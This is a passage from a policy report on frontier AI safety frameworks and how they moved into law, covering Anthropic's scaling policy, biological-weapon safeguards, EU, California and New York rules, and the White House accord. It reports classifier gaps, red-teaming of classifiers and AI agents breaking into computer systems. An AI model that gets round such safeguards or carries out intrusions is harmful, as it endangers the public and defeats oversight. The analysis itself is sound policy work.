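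Most reports may not get a full review. The policy requires one only if a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that outsiders can't assess it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request a review at other times, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that it had not done so for the August report. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but under the policy this check will not cover "substantive outcomes." The chemical industry's auditors had the same limitation.

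Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the August report's honesty. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the review found the report mostly candid but one section more reassuring than the full record allowed. Anthropic accepted the criticism and published it. The exercise may have been useful, but Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, so its review can't replace the kind of outside check that investors expect of a company's accounts.

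### From responsible scaling to if-then commitments

The explanation of why a framework should prevent a catastrophe came mainly from METR, not from any of these comparisons. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on its first policy and published its own proposal a week later. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies the level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous until the protections improve.

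This is theorizing, and the general failing it describes is that AI capabilities may grow faster than the measures that keep them safe. Any developer can check whether this applies to it, whatever kind of model it makes. The remedy is to make further development depend on tests. METR wanted a good policy to cover five matters:

- Limits: which observations would show that it may be unsafe to continue.
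- Protections: which safeguards are necessary at the current level.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs.
- Response: whether it is ready to pause if its protections fall behind.
- Accountability: how outsiders can verify that it keeps its word, and how it may change the policy.

METR wrote openly that it wanted to appeal both to people who sought a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups disagreed about how soon a dangerous model would arrive, but this rule didn't require them to settle that first. Work would continue unless tests found a dangerous ability, in which case it would stop until the protections were good enough. METR offered both groups the same argument, whereas the founders of the Canadian HIV council gave each group a different one.

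The appeal depends on METR's stated assumption that the tests are accurate enough. METR also warned that the science of such tests was very new, and that the tests might miss real dangers or keep raising false alarms.

Some readers feared that governments would accept these policies instead of regulation. In October 2023 METR revised its page to stress that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and that it did not intend them to replace laws. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was more enthusiastic. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling" and argued that campaigners for a pause lacked a coherent policy of their own.

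Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with its wording, made the idea still more general. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, he called such rules "if-then commitments" and included a promise to delay a model if its safeguards were not ready. A company can make one without adopting Anthropic's levels or METR's vocabulary, and a government can put one in a law.

The phrase is easy to remember partly because it leaves so much out. It covers METR's limits and protections, but not who runs the test or who checks the result. A developer can make an if-then promise and never check whether the condition has been met.

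By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had the same structure, but its commitments were firm. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, later changed his mind about such promises. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky supported loosening them in 2026 and now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

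### From a threat to a safeguard: biological weapons

The theory behind the frameworks is easiest to judge in a particular case. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Applied to biology, the full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some people would use a biological weapon if they could make one, and a lack of expertise is what stops them.
2. A model that significantly helps someone with a basic technical background would remove this obstacle.
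3. Tests can show whether a model gives that much help.
4. If it does, safeguards can keep dangerous users from getting the help.
5. Fewer of them will then succeed, and a catastrophe becomes less likely.

The first step is the threat model, which describes who might do harm and how. There is some evidence that such people exist. Anthropic (2026) listed biological misuse among the kinds of activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, although trying to misuse a chatbot is far from building a weapon.

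The main doubt is whether written instructions are what such people lack. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, challenges the importance of tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows what a determined person can do, but making explosives is a poor guide to producing viruses, which need living cells to grow in. It seems safest to say that expertise is one of several obstacles, and that nobody knows how much of it a chatbot can replace.

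The second step sets the capability threshold. Under the policy, a model meets it if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The policy doesn't define "significantly," so readers might disagree about whether a model that cuts a two-year project to 18 months qualifies.

Anthropic applied this threshold to Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, in the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of independent notes on the card, Anthropic judged that the model had likely crossed the threshold. The threshold's vague wording did little harm here because the company applied the safeguards without first establishing whether the model had crossed it.

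Vagueness matters more for the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons and calls for stronger protection. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. A model now crosses it only if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The earlier wording covered models that significantly help attackers, so the iXBT article calls the change a softening. Anthropic says the new wording fits the real threat better, and both descriptions could be right.

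The third step depends on evaluation. The notes on the system card report that Mythos Preview could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time, and could combine knowledge from different fields. This is good reason for caution, but the evidence is about experts and the threshold concerns people with basic training. The difference matters because a beginner might spend a month following a wrong answer that an expert would be able to recognize and ignore.

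A more direct test would give beginners a harmless laboratory task and let half of them use the model. Such trials need many people. Suppose 5 percent of beginners succeed without the model and 10 percent succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, a standard statistical test would miss this doubling more than four times out of five. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 435 people in each group. Brent and McKelvey warn that inadequate tests can create a false sense of security, and a small trial that finds no difference could easily do so.

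For the fourth step, Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. It also limits who can get exemptions, pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's files from theft. The company reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that by October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding weaknesses in the classifiers. It compared the system with paid outsiders' attempts on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and judged that it had met its goal of at least matching them. This is useful evidence that Anthropic can find weaknesses, but Anthropic graded its own result, and the result doesn't show that few weaknesses remain.

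A safeguard also works only if it is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. The iXBT article adds that about 50,000 contractors used these platforms, and that a setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping. Testers trying to trick the classifiers would not have found this problem, because it lay in whether the classifiers ran at all. After finding it, Anthropic had a model search all the conversations. The search flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and a closer reading of 62 found no clear malicious use. Anthropic acknowledged that other unknown gaps were now more likely.

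Stricter blocking also stops more harmless conversations. If ten of every 10 million biology conversations involve someone planning harm, a classifier that wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless conversations will block about 100,000 of those to catch at most ten harmful ones. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because people who intend harm can make their requests look like ordinary research.

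The last step, from safeguards to lower risk, has the least evidence. According to the notes on the system card, Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible." No AI-assisted biological catastrophe has occurred, but such events are so rare that this would probably be true without the safeguards too. A person blocked by one company's classifier can also try another company's model. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the overall risk depends on several developers.

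These doubts compound because the conclusion depends on every step. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of the five steps, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59 percent sure of the whole argument. That might be enough to justify keeping the safeguards, which could prevent a disaster at modest cost, but it is a weak reason to call a model safe.

### The missing numbers

Older safety fields usually have explicit limits on acceptable risk. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Several critics say AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without setting any such limit.

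*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects critics' objections to the frameworks. Siméon Campos and colleagues found that the frameworks depart significantly from normal risk management. Atoosa Kasirzadeh objected to loosely defined thresholds and to top levels that developers had left open, and wanted precise quantitative limits. The British government had recommended thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase that reasonable people could interpret differently.

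Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it set no limit on how likely such an event could be, and the 2026 policy replaced the figures with a general reference to the most severe harms. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." One reader might take "very low" to mean one chance in a thousand each year and another one in a million, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic thinks the risk has grown.

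Anthropic replies that it can't yet be more exact. According to its change log, the science of evaluation is not mature enough to show precisely how large a safety margin a model needs, and tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or be too cautious. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that, as a result, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The company would like third parties, ideally backed by governments, to decide which arguments are adequate.

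This reply has considerable merit. Airlines fly tens of millions of flights a year, so a bad estimate of how often a part fails soon shows up in the records. Nobody could check an estimate that a model has a one in 50,000 chance of causing a pandemic, and a precise figure might make a guess look like a measurement. But a company that is uncertain can still publish a range, or say how much risk it would refuse to accept. Leonie Koessler and colleagues, whom Pistillo cites among those who want numerical limits, suggested a compromise in 2024. Developers would use risk limits to help choose their capability thresholds, but would still base most decisions on the thresholds, which are easier to test.

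Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, proposes breaking each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities," smaller skills that the larger one requires. For a biological weapon, one might be working out from a beginner's description why a cell culture has died. Standards bodies would agree on a list, and every developer would test for the same skills. Testers could then compare results, though the method would not produce a probability.

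Anthropic has been moving from prescribed tests to general arguments. Its reasons are respectable, since fixing a list of skills too early could lock in the wrong tests. But outsiders can check a test result more easily than a "strong argument," and for now Anthropic itself judges how strong its argument is.

### Whether the comparisons persuaded anyone

Anthropic's documents show that it used the comparison with biosafety levels, but not that anyone adopted a framework because of it. Other developers' frameworks suggest that the comparison wasn't essential. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 rated risks from low to critical, and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 defined "Critical Capability Levels." Both tied stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities without basing their schemes on biosafety, so this if-then structure evidently spread more widely than the comparison.

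That doesn't prove that the argument caused adoption either. Rivals may have copied Anthropic without caring about the reasoning, or published something because governments were pressing them to. The biosafety comparison may have helped in settings that don't appear in the published frameworks, such as a meeting with officials who knew about laboratories. To find out, researchers would need minutes and interviews like those from the Canadian accountants and HIV groups, and preferably a record of which arguments failed.

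Advocates seem to choose the model to suit the audience. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) recommends the same kind of framework to Chinese regulators, but connects it to China's emergency system rather than relying on biosafety levels. That system divides the response to earthquakes, epidemics and accidents into four phases: prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Setting thresholds in advance belongs to prevention, and regular testing belongs to monitoring. The paper compares this work to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

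Chinese officials had already made part of this connection in February 2025, when a national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The comparison is incomplete because a framework of this kind covers little of rescue and recovery. The paper is a proposal, so it shows which comparison Zhang and colleagues expected to persuade Chinese regulators, but not whether it did.

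## How AI safety frameworks spread and entered law

When Anthropic published its framework on September 19, 2023, no law anywhere required one. On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a statute that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. That is quick compared with DNA screening, which still had no general federal statute requiring it after 17 years.

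### Promises to governments

On July 21, 2023, before the first safety framework appeared, seven leading developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them to find faults. They also promised to guard the files of unreleased models, share information about risks, and report publicly what their models could and could not do. They did not promise to set capability thresholds or to stop if a test went badly.

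Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September. The July text had covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so it would have placed almost no obligations on companies behind the leaders. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

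President Biden made part of this a legal duty in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators later reused the threshold.

The British government asked developers for their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On May 21, 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia each promised to publish a safety framework before a third summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nobody could penalize a company that missed this deadline. Each framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks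 below the thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) compared the few frameworks published by then. Those frameworks shared most of what METR had asked for in 2023, including conditions for halting. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks or drafts in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, out of the twenty that had signed.

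The timing suggests that the deadline caused many of these adoptions. An argument that METR had published 17 months earlier is unlikely to have persuaded six companies in the same fortnight. The argument still mattered, because the officials and companies who drafted the Seoul text used its structure of thresholds, safeguards and a promise to stop.

### China

The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the safety commitments in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made separate safety commitments through a government-backed industry alliance. The following July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a full framework with thresholds. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a new edition of its guidance on AI risks, which covered the loss of human control. The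 commitments, the framework and the guidance are all non-binding.

China's binding rules are older than any frontier safety framework, but they mostly address other harms. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register the chatbot. Officials are concerned largely with what the chatbot tells people. Chinese regulators could add tests for dangerous abilities to this procedure. American officials had no such procedure, which is one reason company frameworks became so important in the United States.

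### Europe's code

The European Union was the first to back AI safety frameworks with law. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The duty is broad, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet it. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

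A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the Commission's AI Office. The framework divides each risk into tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Before releasing a model, the company submits a report on the risks, and in most cases it must have outside evaluators test the model.

The company still decides where the tiers begin, but unlike under a purely voluntary framework, an official can tell it that its decision is inadequate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models.

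### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and then appointed a group of experts, who recommended more transparency. SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, largely follows that approach.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with their reasons. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1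 billion in damage. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York took a similar route. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a provision that also barred releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register by that date with a new state office called DIGIT, which opened a registration portal in November 2026. They must also send DIGIT a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

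| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training calculations | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Usually necessary under the code | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach |
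| Largest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.002 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. Europe could in theory fine the larger company $1.5 billion. The state laws probably rely more on embarrassment, and on the evidence an official finding would give others with claims against the company.

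Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes requirements similar to California's, plus independent safety compliance audits. If the auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, they can find a skipped test but not a badly chosen threshold.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who should check AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify developers. A certified developer would have had a defense against lawsuits over injury or damage caused by its model. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but certifiers competing for their business might have been tempted to be lenient. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end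 of 2025.

### A promise and the law that resembles it

The difference between a company's promise and the law is clearest when the two cover the same subject. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy had a clause on what would happen if a model became dangerous. SB 53 also covers safeguards:

| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. | A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it applies safeguards in response to its assessments of catastrophic risk. |

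The first would require Anthropic to hold back a model, while the second requires a developer to explain its approach and follow it. A framework that called for releasing the model with a warning label could satisfy the wording of the statute. When Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the law required it to publish the change and its reasons but did not prevent the change.

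California and New York thus made some parts of the voluntary practice compulsory and left others to the company:

| Part of a framework | What the law requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | A description of how the company sets and assesses them | Which abilities count, and how much is too much |
| Tests | An account of the assessments before release | Which tests to run and what result is reassuring |
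| Safeguards | A description, and conduct that matches it | Which safeguards to use and whether they are enough |
| Revisions | Publication within 30 days, with reasons | Whether to make the framework stricter or looser |

Legislators had a fair reason not to set thresholds in law, because a threshold fixed in 2025 might not have made sense two years later. But even if all companies keep their promises, as such a law requires, they may still not be safe.

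Legal enforcement may also discourage developers from making precise promises. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer that promises 40 named tests breaks the law if it runs 39, so a safety team that wants to commit to exact numbers may now have to persuade the company's lawyers first.

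In New York, a new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. An outside expert who compares twelve frameworks can identify the one with the weakest wording. Public criticism may matter to that company even if the state can't order it to choose a different threshold.

### The White House accord

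There was still no comprehensive federal law on AI in early December 2026. The White House instead obtained another set of promises. On September 29, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers, Trump signed a one-page accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It has four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats.
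2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator also assesses the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The National Law Review notes that this arrangement is familiar in regulated industries. It is another case of mimicry, here of corporate audits. Unlike the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had signed, the accord has no capability thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

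The accord's wording is also weaker than reports suggested. Trump called it "morally binding," but the signers wrote that they believe each company "should" implement the four layers, so a company that failed to do so would not clearly have broken its word. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes a more definite statement near the end, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this," whether or not a law requires it. Just before that, the signers accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies that signed in 2023 had gone further, expecting regulation to replace their commitments.

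The administration then set up a body to follow the matter. Under the plan that Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported, the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead a "Super Intelligence Force." It formally adopted a charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported. On December 3 its members met the companies and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

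- By December 31, 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting its controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, the companies have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because anybody can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't specify what the auditor must examine or how good the controls have to be. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord itself nonbinding. Since no one has announced a penalty, "nonbinding" seems the better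 word for both the accord and its deadlines.

### Paris and Dumfries House

Two international texts followed within ten weeks. On November 9, Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands issued the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirms a "common responsibility" for building AI that is safe and widely available. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports more concrete pledges by the companies to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when something goes wrong. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

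The Dumfries House Principles are even more general. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, ran the talks that followed. The foundation published the ten principles on December 4. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles call for technology that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and describe caution with frontier AI as common sense.

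Some news reports named companies that had "signed" the Dumfries House Principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) instead lists participants who contributed, including people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. The foundation also says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. An inspector could not check whether a company had been prudent in the principles' sense. The principles will probably serve as moral support for people who argue for a specific rule elsewhere. Lawrence and Suddaby would call this changing normative associations.

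### How a public promise can become enforceable

A company can get into legal trouble for breaking a public promise, even if no statute required it to make the promise. American law forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the FTC enforces this ban. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was injured.

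The FTC made privacy policies enforceable by treating false statements in them as deception. American websites began posting these policies in the 1990s, although few laws required them to. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of misleading members about how it used their information, and the company settled. Facebook settled a similar case in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking the terms. The FTC's power is limited because a first deception usually leads to an order to stop, with large penalties only if the company breaks that order.

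An AI safety framework only partly fits this pattern. A developer could argue that its customers never read the framework and chose the model for its price. The FTC would have an easier case if the company had also made the promise in its advertising. The accord's "should" would also be hard to enforce, although a lawyer could base an argument on the later sentence about being "committed".

The FTC is already investigating two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the inquiry to the summer of 2026. The first public reports, including Walker (2026), *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, came on September 30. On October 14 the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas. According to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*,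 each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also plans to question executives and send demands to outside AI organizations.

The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence, and receiving one does not mean a company has been accused of wrongdoing. By early December, the agency had not announced a complaint against either company. But it requested both marketing materials and incident records, which suggests that its staff want to compare what the companies told people with what happened.

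State officials can bring similar cases. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the subpoenas went out, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The suit concerns everyday use of the chatbot rather than catastrophic risk, but a ruling on what counts as a misleading safety claim could affect claims about both.

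People who have suffered harm can also use these frameworks in negligence suits. Suppose a developer's framework promises a hacking test before every release. The developer skips the test to meet a launch date, and a customer uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could cite the framework as evidence that the developer knew what care was reasonable. It could also point to competitors that run the test, and under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* it might win even if most competitors don't run it.

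The hospital would then have to prove that the skipped test would have revealed the ability, that the developer would have added safeguards, and that those safeguards would have stopped this customer. The developer would reply that the hacker is to blame. American courts usually treat a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of carelessness rather than proof, partly because a stricter approach would punish companies for setting high standards.

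Since January 2026, a California law has prevented defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. New European rules on defective products expressly include software and apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under these rules, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. New York's RAISE Act doesn't let private individuals sue over violations, but it leaves their other legal rights in place.

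FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has also suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test results in a hack, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. This liability would include harm from models that a company had never released, which most promises to consumers don't cover.

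### Three views of the accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the case for the accord. Companies can change their controls as the technology changes, and auditors may find a fault before anyone is hurt. A company can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the auditors' records will help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also thinks that the FTC could punish a company that breaks its public promise, and that courts might in time treat the four layers as industry custom, which would affect companies that never signed.

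Much of this depends on what the accord leaves out. As the National Law Review points out, it sets no standard for an auditor's qualifications or independence, and companies don't have to publish audit results. A court can learn little about whether a company was reckless from an auditor who saw only what the company chose to show. Cato itself objects that the accord doesn't limit what the government may do to a company it considers in breach. This is a practical concern because Ferguson is investigating two of the signers while helping lead the task force that oversees the accord.

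A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies takes a harsher view of the accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official worked for the committee that screens foreign investment, which has to make such agreements effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Government lawyers there would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company has violated a term worded that way. The official finds the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments and sees nothing in it that changes the companies' commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead.

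This criticism is mostly right about the September 29 text. The dates agreed in December partly address it, since it is possible to verify whether a company has hired an auditor. But they do not make the accord enforceable, and a company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly auditor on December 31.

AI Central, a blog, argues that the accord protects the companies that signed it. It claims that every leading developer already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so if Congress turns the four layers into law, the signers will already meet the rules they wrote, while smaller companies and developers who publish their models openly will have to pay for new staff and auditors. The blog adds that Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a moat against competitors.

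This view is hard to reconcile with the previous one. The accord only says what companies "should" do, which places no burden on a new company, so it can keep out competitors only if somebody makes it binding. AI Central also acknowledges that the signers had publicly asked for stricter, compulsory rules earlier in September, and the deadline for forming internal teams suggests that some signers may not have had everything in place. Nvidia's participation also fits this view poorly, because it sells chips to the companies that the others would supposedly shut out.

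The concern about later legislation is more serious, since the six companies took part in the discussions and their smaller rivals did not. The accord has no revenue threshold, but legislators can reduce the danger by exempting small firms. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up with 30 employees would not have to publish a framework.

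### What Congress might codify

The leading proposal in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

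Technology companies have long wanted a single national rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's objection that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws. Companies therefore can't safely ignore these laws unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

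Congress now looks less likely to do so. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and on November 19 Trahan outlined a new version of her bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the new version would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

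Trump will still be president when the new Congress meets in January, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Disagreement over states' power to regulate AI doesn't follow party lines neatly. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed even a three-year limit on state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI." A trade group's president replied that companies need consistent requirements across all 50 states.

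Under a federal floor, somebody would also have to decide which state laws are more protective. The comparison is easy for reporting deadlines, since 72 hours is shorter than 15 days. It would be much harder if Congress required an audit of a model's dangerous abilities and Illinois required an audit of whether the company had followed its own framework.

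## Whether AI developers keep to their frameworks, and what revisions show

AI developers' safety frameworks, the developers' conduct and the effect on risk each need separate evidence, as was the case in the chemical industry. An auditor can confirm that a company fully followed its framework without learning whether the framework is any good, and a company can publish an excellent framework and ignore it.

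### How good the documents are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They gave equal weight to identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, if the framework never mentioned it, to 100 percent, if the framework covered it fully. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider."

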